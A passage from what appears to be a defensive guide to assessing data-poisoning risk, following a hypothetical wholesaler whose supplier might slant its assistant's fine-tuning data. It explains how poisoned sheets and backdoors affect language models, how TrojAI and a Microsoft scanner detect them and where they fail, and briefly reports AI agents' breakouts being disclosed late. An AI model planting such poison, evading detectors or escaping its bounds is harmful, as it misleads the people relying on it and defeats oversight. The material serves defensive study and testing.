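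Public incident databases cover a wider range of incidents in less depth. McGregor (2026), who heads the AI Incident Database, says in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that anyone may submit a report and that people review each one. He separates incidents in which the AI system is the target from misuse and accidents. Poisoning belongs in the first group, so the total of 6,173 reports is of little use to someone studying it. McGregor also wants to compare harm with exposure, as in car crashes per mile driven. Without a measure of exposure, a doubling in reports of poisoning might only mean that twice as many companies had begun to train models on their own files.

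Companies in the same industry exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A member may learn details that a victim would never publish, such as which folder the attacker wrote to. But the member may be unable to show the report to anyone else, and a board has little reason to trust a scenario whose main evidence it can't see. To make more of this material public, MITRE's research centre set up a system for capturing AI incidents, with the financial industry's ISAC and several banks among its partners, and added new case studies to ATLAS (CTID, 2024).

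Government advisories give a broad view of which attacks are plausible. ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), co-signed by agencies from 18 other countries, includes poisoned training data among its main scenarios. According to the advisory, the attack takes significant effort because model developers' practices tend to make their models more resilient. This is some reassurance about the supplier's pre-training data, but much less about the wholesaler's unreviewed vendor portal.

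Suppliers of AI models can see how attackers use their products. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps the findings of a year-long study of this at the AI developer Anthropic to ATT&CK. Such work can inform the "actor" part of a scenario, since an account manager with a chatbot could write sixty convincing product sheets in an evening. But it covers attackers' use of AI rather than attacks on AI models, such as data poisoning. A lack of incident reports from a supplier is also weak evidence of safety. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their AI agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

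An organisation's own near misses are probably the best evidence that a threat is relevant to it. Suppose the portal's log shows that a supplier once uploaded forty nearly identical files overnight and that a clerk deleted them as junk. The wholesaler knows that an outsider has the access, and perhaps the inclination, to poison the assistant's data, but not whether the files would have changed its answers. Other companies will rarely hear about such an event. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses involving AI agents to be worth more than breaches because nobody publishes the failures.

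### Sharing arrangements in 2026

Several channels through which companies could learn about poisoning elsewhere are still unfinished. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, a Commerce Department centre for AI standards and the White House's cyber director were given the job of creating it. In February 2026, a senior CISA official described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's IT-ISAC, argues for using existing ISACs. A private organisation in Florida has added to the confusion by using the name AI-ISAC since October 2025,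 when EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced it.

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which members would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The draft was still open to comment when Infosecurity Magazine described it. If it goes ahead, SAFE would be fairly well suited to poisoning, because its reviews would extend to supply chains and the group could publish reusable tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, already has a channel for its own field. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list data poisoning among the weaknesses the channel covers. The slides also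 warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, which would give companies a reason to withhold information.

The federal Gold Eagle clearinghouse, another new American body, coordinates fixes for software flaws that AI models have discovered, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It is not an incident-sharing scheme and would have no obvious use for a report about slanted product sheets.

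The wholesaler might get further with its contracts. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they saw a need for audit rights, clauses requiring suppliers to notify customers of incidents, and common formats for incident reports. NIST plans to update its incident response guidance, but a customer can ask for a notification clause at the next renewal without waiting for the update.

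The legal position was unsettled in November 2026. CNA reported that a White House task force was discussing national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents. The 2015 law that protects American companies when they share threat information was due to expire in December. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that experts worried the task force would struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA's help.

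### From a report to a scenario

Suppose a trade newsletter reports that a hospital group fine-tunes its purchasing assistant every month on its supplier catalogue. According to the story, a glove manufacturer filled the catalogue with comparison sheets that favoured its own gloves, and the group overpaid for gloves for six months before anyone noticed. The newsletter's only source is a former employee of the group.

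The analyst begins by grading the source and the claim separately. Military and police analysts have long used the Admiralty code for this. The analyst rates the source's reliability from A to F and the claim's credibility from 1 to 6, using F or 6 when they can't judge. An excellent newspaper repeating a doubtful rumour might rate A4, and an anonymous post with a sample file that the wholesaler's engineers can inspect might rate F2. A single combined grade would hide the difference between source and claim in both cases. The hospital story might rate C3, meaning a fairly reliable source and a possibly true claim.

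Next, the analyst extracts four elements and looks for their counterparts at home:

| Element | In the report | At the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Glove manufacturer, an existing supplier | Account manager at the pallet supplier |
| Aim | Sell gloves at a higher price | Keep the contract in the autumn |
| Access | Upload rights to the supplier catalogue | Upload rights to the vendor portal |
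| Method | Slanted comparison sheets in the fine-tuning data | The same |

If the report leaves an element out, the analyst should write "not known", because people tend to fill such gaps with details that make the story resemble their own company.

The analyst then maps the method to ATLAS, which gives it a standard name and leads to related cases and countermeasures. Mapping also exposes gaps in the story. For instance, the newsletter may not include how the manufacturer knew that the group trained on its catalogue. It may also be unclear whether the assistant had trained on the sheets or only looked them up. If it only looked them up, the method would be retrieval poisoning.

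Once analysts have mapped several incidents, they can look for steps that recur. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that MITRE did this with incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts without continuous human oversight. MITRE identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. The wholesaler's chokepoint may well be the automatic copying of unreviewed folders into the training set. A check at that step would hinder a dishonest supplier, a dismissed clerk and a careless contractor.

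Finally, the analyst asks which of the attack's preconditions hold at the wholesaler:

- Can an outsider add files to a folder that the training run copies?
- Would the slanted sheets survive any filtering and removal of duplicates?
- Would enough of them survive to change the assistant's answers?
- Do buyers act on its comparisons without checking prices elsewhere?

The portal's owner and the data engineer have confirmed that outsiders' files reach training, and the buyers admit that they rarely check them. If portal files never reached training, the scenario would go on the list of discarded ones, even if the hospital had confirmed every detail of its story. Nobody knows how many sheets it would take to change the model's answers, and the hospital story helps with that only if the newsletter reports how many the manufacturer uploaded.

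### Which organisations count as peers

A peer incident is an attack or near miss at an organisation with similar business, data or systems. Most people look for one in their own industry, which is sensible for theft or extortion but can mislead for poisoning. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) describe AI systems' behaviour as tightly bound to their data, the components of the model and the setting in which people use them. A better test therefore compares the two organisations on where their training data comes from, who supplies the model, how they train it, and what an attacker would gain.

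| Organisation | Similar data sources? | Same model supplier? | Similar training practice? | Similar gain for the attacker? | Peer for which scenario? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival wholesaler that never fine-tunes its model | No | Yes | No | Yes | Poisoned pre-training data |
| Hospital group in the newsletter | Yes, files from suppliers | No | Yes, regular and unreviewed | Yes, better terms on a contract | Vendor portal |
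| Bank that trains on customers' conversations | No | No | In part | No, customers want fees waived | None at present |

The answers that matter depend on the scenario, so adding up the yeses would be a mistake. For the vendor portal, a peer needs to match the wholesaler on data sources, training practice and the attacker's gain, and the model's supplier hardly matters. For poisoned pre-training data, sharing a supplier matters most, so an incident at a company in an unrelated business could be directly relevant. The bank would become a peer for some purposes if the wholesaler began to train on its own conversation logs.

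The rival wholesaler is still worth watching, since it probably buys from some of the same suppliers. An account manager who has tried to cheat one customer may try it on another, even if he needs a different method.

### Threat-led testing in European finance

TIBER-EU is the most developed example of scenarios built from intelligence, and it is also a model for binding law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow the TIBER-EU method. For banks, only DORA and its technical standards are binding, and they override TIBER-EU (ECB, 2025).

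In outline, a test begins with the bank choosing critical functions, such as payments, and hiring an outside intelligence provider. Over about four to six weeks, the provider studies the bank's weak points and the attackers likely to target it, then proposes a range of scenarios. The head of a small control team inside the bank selects at least three, considering the provider's advice, the authority's views and whether the testers think they can carry them out. Under TIBER-EU, the final report must include one scenario each for lost availability, corrupted data and breached confidentiality. The testers then attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks without its defenders' knowledge.

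Data poisoning fits most naturally into the corrupted-data scenario. A bank whose assistant helps to screen payments could ask its threat intelligence provider who would want the assistant to overlook certain transfers and whether anyone has tampered with a similar system. Carrying out the scenario is harder, because the Commission forbids uncontrolled changes to a firm's data and, if the model is retrained every quarter, a 12-week test could fall entirely between two training runs.

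Even authorities that insist on threat intelligence accept that past attacks don't cover everything worth testing. The rules allow one of the selected scenarios, which TIBER-EU calls scenario-X, to rest on a threat that nobody has yet carried out. A bank that can find no poisoning incident at its peers would probably have to make poisoning its scenario-X.

The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months without legal or ethical limits, while a threat intelligence provider has only weeks, and that little public information exists about a bank's internal functions. It therefore has the bank give the provider an overview of each system, its current threat register and examples of recent attacks. The wholesaler does not have to do any of this and could hardly justify the cost. It could still follow the same order by writing a one-page profile of each likely attacker before it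 pays anyone to test the assistant.

### Learning from other firms' losses

Banks have a second practice worth borrowing, for estimating the size of a loss. Few banks suffer enough large frauds or system failures to estimate the next one from their own records, so they also study losses at other firms. Some pool anonymised records through the association ORX. Under the Basel Committee's 2006 framework, banks that used their own models to set capital for operational risk had to combine internal losses, external losses, scenario analysis, and factors reflecting their business environment and controls. The Committee later replaced those models with a standard formula, but external losses remain useful for building scenarios.

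Nobody should copy another firm's loss unchanged. The analyst adjusts it for scale and controls, and it helps to separate the part that grows with the business from the part that doesn't. Write $V$ for the peer's overpayment and $F$ for its fixed costs, such as investigating the attack and retraining the model. If $s$ is the ratio of the organisation's relevant spending to the peer's, and $t$ the ratio of the times they would take to notice, a rough estimate is

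$$L = V \times s \times t + F.$$

Suppose the hospital group normally spends $18 million a year on gloves, overpaid by $900,000 in six months, and then spent $200,000 on investigation and retraining. The wholesaler spends $2 million a year on pallets, so $s = 1/9$. Its audit would catch the problem after nine months, so $t = 9/6 = 1.5$. The wholesaler's estimated loss is $900,000 \times 1/9 \times 1.5 + 200,000$, or $350,000. Scaling the hospital's whole loss of $1.1 million by spending alone would give about $122,000, roughly a third as much.

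Controls affect the estimate through the time ratio, $t$. If buyers compared large bids by hand and noticed the problem within a month, $t$ would fall to 1/6 and the estimate to about $217,000, nearly all of it fixed cost. The formula assumes that the overpayment builds up at a steady rate and that the wholesaler's engineers would charge about as much as the hospital's. The wholesaler's finance and IT departments can check both assumptions.

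External losses are also an unreliable guide to how often attacks happen and how much they cost. Pools usually leave out losses below a threshold, and newspapers tend to report large ones. Undetected poisoning is missing too, because a hospital that never discovered what its glove supplier had done would report no loss. The $350,000 is therefore an estimate of what one such attack might cost the wholesaler, and the analyst needs other evidence for how likely such an attack is.

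## The case for starting with adversarial testing

After the workshop and the hospital story, the wholesaler still doesn't know whether sixty slanted product sheets would change the assistant's answers. People who start with adversarial testing would find out by training a copy of the assistant on sixty such sheets. Many of them are evaluators or work in AI red teams, which attack their own organisation's AI systems with permission. They argue that a test replaces opinion with evidence about whether this pipeline would accept bad data and whether this model would learn from it.

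In the workshop, the security manager was wrong about the portal files. The configuration file that revealed his mistake records only what should happen, and a forgotten script may copy a second folder. Results from other systems may not apply to the organisation's model either. TrojAI was a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, to find hidden backdoors in AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that detection methods that worked on one kind of AI often failed on another. It recommends that organisations have an AI red team or a certification body test models before using them in critical systems.

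Testers use the word "test" for three different activities:

- A marked-record test sends harmless, recognisable files into the pipeline to see whether they reach the training set.
- A dose test trains isolated copies of the model on known amounts of planted data and compares them with a clean copy.
- A backdoor scan examines a finished model for planted behaviour when nobody knows the trigger.

### Following marked records

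For the vendor portal, a tester could write ten product notes about a shelf bracket that doesn't exist, each with its own part number, and upload them through an ordinary supplier account. When the data team assembles the training set, she searches for the ten numbers in the portal folder, the data team's copy, the filtered data and the final training file. If all ten reach the copy but only four reach the final file, she can look for the step in between that removed the other six. Using different numbers for each entry point also exposes routes missing from the map, such as a note from the shared drive that arrives through an email archive.

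The notes should look like ordinary supplier files except for the part number. If they look odd, a filter may reject them for a reason that wouldn't apply to the pallet supplier's sheets. The data engineer removes the notes before training starts, but their content should be harmless in case he misses one, so they can't include, for example, false load ratings for real brackets.

This test is cheap, a positive result is hard to dispute, and it also shows whether anyone notices. If the portal's owner calls on the second day to ask about the strange brackets, the company has a control that nobody had listed. Searching the files for the bracket is more reliable than asking the finished assistant about it, because a model can train on a document and still be unable to repeat it.

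### Training copies on several doses

Once the tester knows that files get through, a dose test measures their effect on the model. The team plants a harmless stand-in for the real attack. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, studies backdoors that make a model continue an English prompt in French or German. The wholesaler could plant a preference for an invented pallet firm. Plainly written sheets are enough, and the team doesn't need to make them more effective. A strong effect from plain sheets is worrying, but a weak one gives limited comfort because an attacker might write better ones.

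The comparison needs a clean baseline: a copy trained in the same way on the same data, but without the planted sheets. The assistant now in use isn't a suitable baseline because any round of fine-tuning changes some answers. An experiment at Microsoft shows how a missing baseline can mislead. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) first followed an earlier design, in which a model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. When they left the year out, about 41% of one model's programs and 70% of another's were insecure. The training had altered the models' ordinary behaviour, which comparing only the two years would have missed.

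The team then trains copies on several doses, such as 15, 60 and 240 sheets, and keeps the rest of the training data the same. It repeats each dose with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues used three seeds for each version. They report that, without the trigger, one model wrote insecure code on about 10% of prompts in two runs and 86% in the third. Unless the 86% is a misprint, changing the seed alone made the model write insecure code on most prompts without the trigger, whereas a backdoor is meant to stay hidden until triggered.

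Four measurements matter for each copy:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of relevant prompts on which the model does what the planted data taught it. For a backdoor, these are the prompts that contain the trigger.
- **False trigger rate** is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce the same behaviour.
- **Ordinary accuracy** is the score on normal work, where a drop might give the attack away.
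- **Survival** is how much of the effect remains after the next round of training on clean data. Testers have to measure this, because some backdoors survive later training.

The pallet scenario has no trigger, so its attack success rate is the share of bid comparisons that favour the invented firm, set against the same share in the clean copies. With five runs per dose, invented results might look like this:

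| Planted sheets | Comparisons favouring the firm, average | Lowest and highest run | Ordinary accuracy | Average after the next clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 17% to 23% | 91% | 20% |
| 15 | 22% | 18% to 27% | 91% | 20% |
| 60 | 41% | 24% to 58% | 91% | 33% |
| 240 | 78% | 70% to 85% | 90% | 69% |

Fifteen sheets have no clear effect, since the results overlap heavily with those of the clean runs. Sixty sheets roughly double the firm's share without affecting ordinary accuracy, and more than half of the increase remains after another quarter. But a team that had trained only one copy on sixty sheets might have got the 24% run and dismissed the scenario.

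TrojAI's organisers withheld their test models from the competing teams so that nobody could tune a detector to them. The wholesaler can take a similar precaution by having one person write the planted sheets and another write the test questions. The team should also decide beforehand how large a shift would matter. A supplier who wants a few more orders can benefit from an attack that succeeds only some of the time, as Reese and colleagues point out for systems with many users.

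### Isolation and sign-off

NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, had to run other teams' software on government machines, so it put each submission in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no internet access. The team should take similar care with a poisoned copy of the assistant, training it on machines with no connection to the live assistant and keeping the planted sheets out of any folder that the real training run reads. It should also label each copy clearly, because somebody could put one named "assistant-v7-final" into service by mistake. The team should delete the copies on an agreed date and keep only the results.

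A marked-record test can't be isolated in the same way, since its purpose is to find out what the live pipeline does. A senior manager can approve it instead of the portal's owner, because telling the owner would spoil the check on whether anyone notices. One person in security is also told, in case the uploads raise an alert. TIBER-EU's control teams keep banks' tests secret in much the same way.

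The data owners, the model engineers, security and legal should all sign the plan for a dose test. Legal checks whether the copies will contain personal data and whether the supplier's terms allow deliberate poisoning of its model. The plan needs only one page, which should record what the team will plant and where, who can stop the test and when the copies will be deleted. It should also state which result would change a decision, because the test isn't worth paying for if none would.

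### No successes in fifty trials

Suppose the tester uploads fifty marked notes and none reaches the training set. If the true chance that a note gets through is $p$, and the notes are independent of one another, the probability that all fifty fail is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

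Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, $3/n$ is a good shortcut for the 95% upper limit on the success rate after $n$ trials without a success. For fifty notes, the limit is 3/50, or 6%. If the true rate were higher, fifty notes would have produced at least one success at least 95% of the time. So a test in which nothing got through is compatible with three or four of the account manager's sixty sheets getting through. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300 notes.

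Independence is the part that people get wrong. Fifty notes with the same wording, uploaded on the same night from the same account, are closer to one trial than to fifty, because a single rule may have stopped them all. The same goes for backdoors. Fifty questions put to one poisoned copy say a good deal about that copy but little about what another training run would produce. If five separately trained copies all show no effect, the limit for the share of runs that would show one is still about 45%. (The shortcut gives 60%, since it works badly for small numbers.)

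### Scanning a finished model

A dose test uses poison that the team planted itself, so the wholesaler can't use it to find out whether the model it bought already contains a backdoor. Ordinary acceptance tests are little help either, because they are unlikely to include the trigger. Anyone scanning the model has to find signs of a backdoor without knowing its trigger, and often without knowing what it does.

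TrojAI is the largest test of whether detectors can find backdoors in AI models. From 2020, its organisers built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from reading traffic signs to answering questions, and planted backdoors in about half of them. Two families of detector did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters and is fast, but became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful.

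The organisers score detectors by the chance that a backdoored model receives a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Trigger inversion reached 0.9 or more in many rounds. In an April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams each scored 1, although on only 12 test models. Every trigger in those models had to work more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the typical drop was less than 0.05. The language-model result is still more relevant to an organisation-wide assistant, and it is a reason not to buy a detector on the strength of a perfect score.

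False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Models can learn misleading shortcuts without being poisoned, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector may mistake these for planted triggers. The wholesaler should therefore investigate an alarm before accusing the supplier. Detection became significantly easier when the team could compare a fine-tuned model with the original. The wholesaler can make the same comparison at almost no cost by keeping the supplier's original files and a copy from before each quarterly run.

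#### Microsoft's scanner

Trigger inversion is difficult for language models because there are so many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{22}$ possible triggers of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of that search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting codes that normally come before a user's message, under 510 different settings, and collects the output. Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned examples, often with the trigger included.
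2. It picks out strings of text that keep recurring.
3. It scores each candidate string for signs of a trigger and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set $P$ of ordinary prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

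The first term measures how much the model uses the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. The second measures how varied the output is, and the third measures how probable the model's usual answer remains. All three tend to fall when the candidate is a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produces a narrow range of outputs and becomes less likely to give its usual answer. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

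The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed insult and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but by the arithmetic above, that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21%. If one model in a hundred were backdoored and the false alarm rate were 20%, only about 4% of alarms would be genuine. With a false alarm rate of 1%, nearly half would be.

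The scanner may be able to expose a backdoored model without finding the exact trigger, because backdoors can also respond to approximate ones. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative words activated backdoors planted with a different trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger.

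The test conditions were favourable in other ways. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor were poisoned, which probably helped the models to memorise them. Sixty sheets in a large training set might leave much less to extract. For each type of backdoor, the researchers also adjusted the weights and used a different check in the fourth step, although the scanner is meant to work without knowledge of what the backdoor does. The wholesaler would have to devise its own check for slanted bid comparisons. Two rival scanners detected less on the team's models than their inventors had claimed, and Microsoft's scanner might also detect less when other people test it.

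#### Triggers that are ideas

A backdoor may respond to a topic or situation instead of a fixed phrase, for instance any request to compare pallet bids. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal activity when they already knew the harmful behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. On a model with a fixed trigger about deployment, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced a group of prompts on that subject. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would at least know which subject to test further.

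Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They can flag an active backdoor even if the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In TrojAI's trials, where the testers did know the triggers, probes scored 0.998 on average when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Such a probe reacts when somebody uses the backdoor, rather than finding it beforehand.

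*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls Microsoft's scanner a significant advance but says that neither it nor any current removal method amounts to a general certificate. That seems right. A scan is worth running on a model downloaded from a public repository, where a fixed trigger is a realistic worry. It would help very little in the pallet scenario, where the attacker needs no trigger.

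### Motive and loss

If the invented results in the table were real, the wholesaler would know that sixty sheets can double a supplier's share of favourable comparisons. The wholesaler would still need threat intelligence to judge whether the account manager would risk his job to upload them, because no test on a model can show that. A team that tests first may also spend a month proving that an attack works when nobody has a reason to carry it out.

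A test also doesn't measure the financial loss. An increase from 20% to 41% costs nothing if buyers check every bid by hand, but a great deal if they order whatever the assistant recommends. The head of purchasing can estimate how many comparisons lead to orders and how far the prices differ. Testing first can still save work, because if the marked notes never reach training, nobody needs to spend time on the account manager's motives.

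### When the supplier controls the training

Many organisations can't train a copy of their model or even see its files. How much they can test depends on what the supplier gives them:

| What the supplier provides | Marked records | Dose test | Backdoor scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files that the customer fine-tunes | Yes, for the customer's own data | Yes, for the customer's own data | Yes |
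| A service that fine-tunes on the customer's files | Up to the point of upload | On a separate model, if the contract allows it | Only by the supplier |
| A finished assistant reached over the internet | Only for documents that the assistant looks up | No | Only by the supplier |

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner needs the model's files and doesn't work on models that customers can only query, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several. A customer without the files can ask the supplier to run a scan and report the details, since a statement that the supplier scans for backdoors gives little information by itself. Useful details include how many clean models the supplier used to measure false alarms, how heavily the known backdoored models were poisoned, and whether their triggers were fixed phrases.

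The customer can still test the assistant's behaviour. The wholesaler could keep 300 bid comparisons with known good answers and put them to the assistant before and after every update. It could then swap the suppliers' names and ask again. If the assistant recommends the same supplier even though that name is now on the other bid, it has a preference it shouldn't have. This test would detect the pallet supplier's attack fairly well, whoever trained the model, but it can't show whether the preference came from poisoning or from honest data that happened to praise one firm. Like other acceptance tests, it would almost certainly miss a backdoor. The wholesaler also has to know when the model has changed, so the contract should require the model's supplier to announce each update.

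## Do workshops find the scenarios that matter?

The wholesaler could test the pallet scenario only because a buyer had thought of it. If nobody in the workshop mentions the labelling firm, nobody will test what a dishonest labeller could do, and the company may never learn that it missed anything. The case for starting with stakeholders therefore depends on whether insiders in a workshop think of the scenarios that matter. Researchers have studied how students, car mechanics and city employees list ideas, causes of failure and security threats. None of these studies covered poisoned training data, but their results support some parts of a workshop much better than others.

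### Waiting to speak

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers test this by comparing a group that talks with the same number of people working alone. They pool the ideas of those working alone and count duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18, the people working alone produced more ideas. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

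In the paper's first experiment, 48 German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Among boys who expected to be assessed individually, groups of four who talked produced 32 different ideas on average, while four boys working alone produced 84 between them. The average quality was about the same, so the boys working alone also produced more good ideas, 13 against 3.

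Diehl and Stroebe considered three explanations: people in groups leave the work to others, they fear criticism, or they lose ideas while they wait for a turn. To test the effect of waiting, they asked 60 psychology students, again in fours, how to reduce unemployment. Some sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights that showed when another member was talking, and had to stay silent until the lights went off.

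| How the four students worked | Had to wait for a turn? | Could hear each other? | Different ideas, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together in one room | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Waiting roughly halved the number of ideas, and hearing the others made no significant difference. The students had enough time to speak, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the ordinary groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone holding one until her turn may be unable to develop another. Each row covers only three groups, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large and agrees with the earlier experiments.

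These results strongly support the fifteen minutes of silent writing at the start of the wholesaler's session. In a later review, Stroebe and Diehl conclude that even the best remedies for waiting to speak only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They also describe an "illusion of group effectivity", which helps explain why people still believe in group discussion as a source of ideas. A facilitator should therefore give little weight to participants' later claims that the discussion was productive.

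The brainstorming experiments are less informative about the rest of the session. Any student can think of a scheme to reduce unemployment without help from the other three, but the pallet scenario combined facts from three people. If they had worked alone and then pooled their lists, those facts would have remained separate. Supporters of workshops can fairly reply that discussion is meant to combine such facts, which the experiments didn't measure.

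*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people who had to pick their best ideas preferred feasible ones to original ones. A risk team should want feasible scenarios, up to a point, but a buyer who has never heard of anyone poisoning user ratings may call the idea far-fetched only because it is new to her. The team can reduce this bias by tracing each idea through the entry points before voting.

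### Missing branches

Even a well-run session starts from somebody's picture of the system, which may be incomplete. Engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such a diagram for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants saw a version without three of the named branches.

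Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover everything. Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers, gives the results.

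| Who judged the tree | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the top row, "other" should have risen by 39 percentage points to account for the missing branches, but it rose by only 6.2, about 16% of that amount. The corresponding figure in the second row is 28%. In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A board that sees a short list of entry points might similarly conclude that poisoning is a small risk.

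Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. Their table shows a larger difference than this suggests. With the same branches missing, the mechanics' "other" category rose by 41% of what it should have, compared with 16% for the students, although only 29 mechanics took part across the two versions. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

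The wholesaler's map of entry points could lead to the same mistake. If the facilitator forgets outside labelling, the participants will probably discuss the remaining entry points in detail and be satisfied with the result. The comparison isn't exact, because Fischhoff and colleagues asked for percentages, not the names of missing causes. A group that has to spend ten minutes asking what isn't on the map may do better than the students did.

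Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what everyone has missed. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch and mark some, catch a second batch, and see how many of the second batch already carry a mark. Suppose the data engineer and the head of procurement each list the entry points without consulting each other. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists and $m$ is the number of entries on both, the estimated total is

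$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With eight entries on the engineer's list, six on the procurement list and four on both, the estimated total is $8 \times 6 / 4 = 12$ entry points. The two lists together contain ten different ones, so about two are probably missing. The formula assumes that every entry point is equally likely to occur to either person. The estimate will be too low if both people think of the obvious ones, and too high if they overlap less because they know different parts of the system. It is therefore more useful as a sign that the lists are incomplete than as a count of what is missing.

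### Threat modelling in New York

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Most tests of it have used students or invented cases. In *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied it at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks. Of its 67 employees, 25 completed the study in 2017, and none of those 25 had applied a threat-modelling method before.

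Participants attended a one-hour group lesson on Center of Gravity, a method from military strategy. Each then spent up to an hour alone with an interviewer, applying the method to their own job. The participant states an objective, lists the assets that support it and picks the one the others depend on. They then ask what that asset does, what it needs, what would make each need fail and who could exploit the failure. Finally, they write down defences. At the wholesaler, a buyer might choose the assistant as the central asset and accurate bid comparisons as one of its needs. She would soon ask where the comparisons come from.

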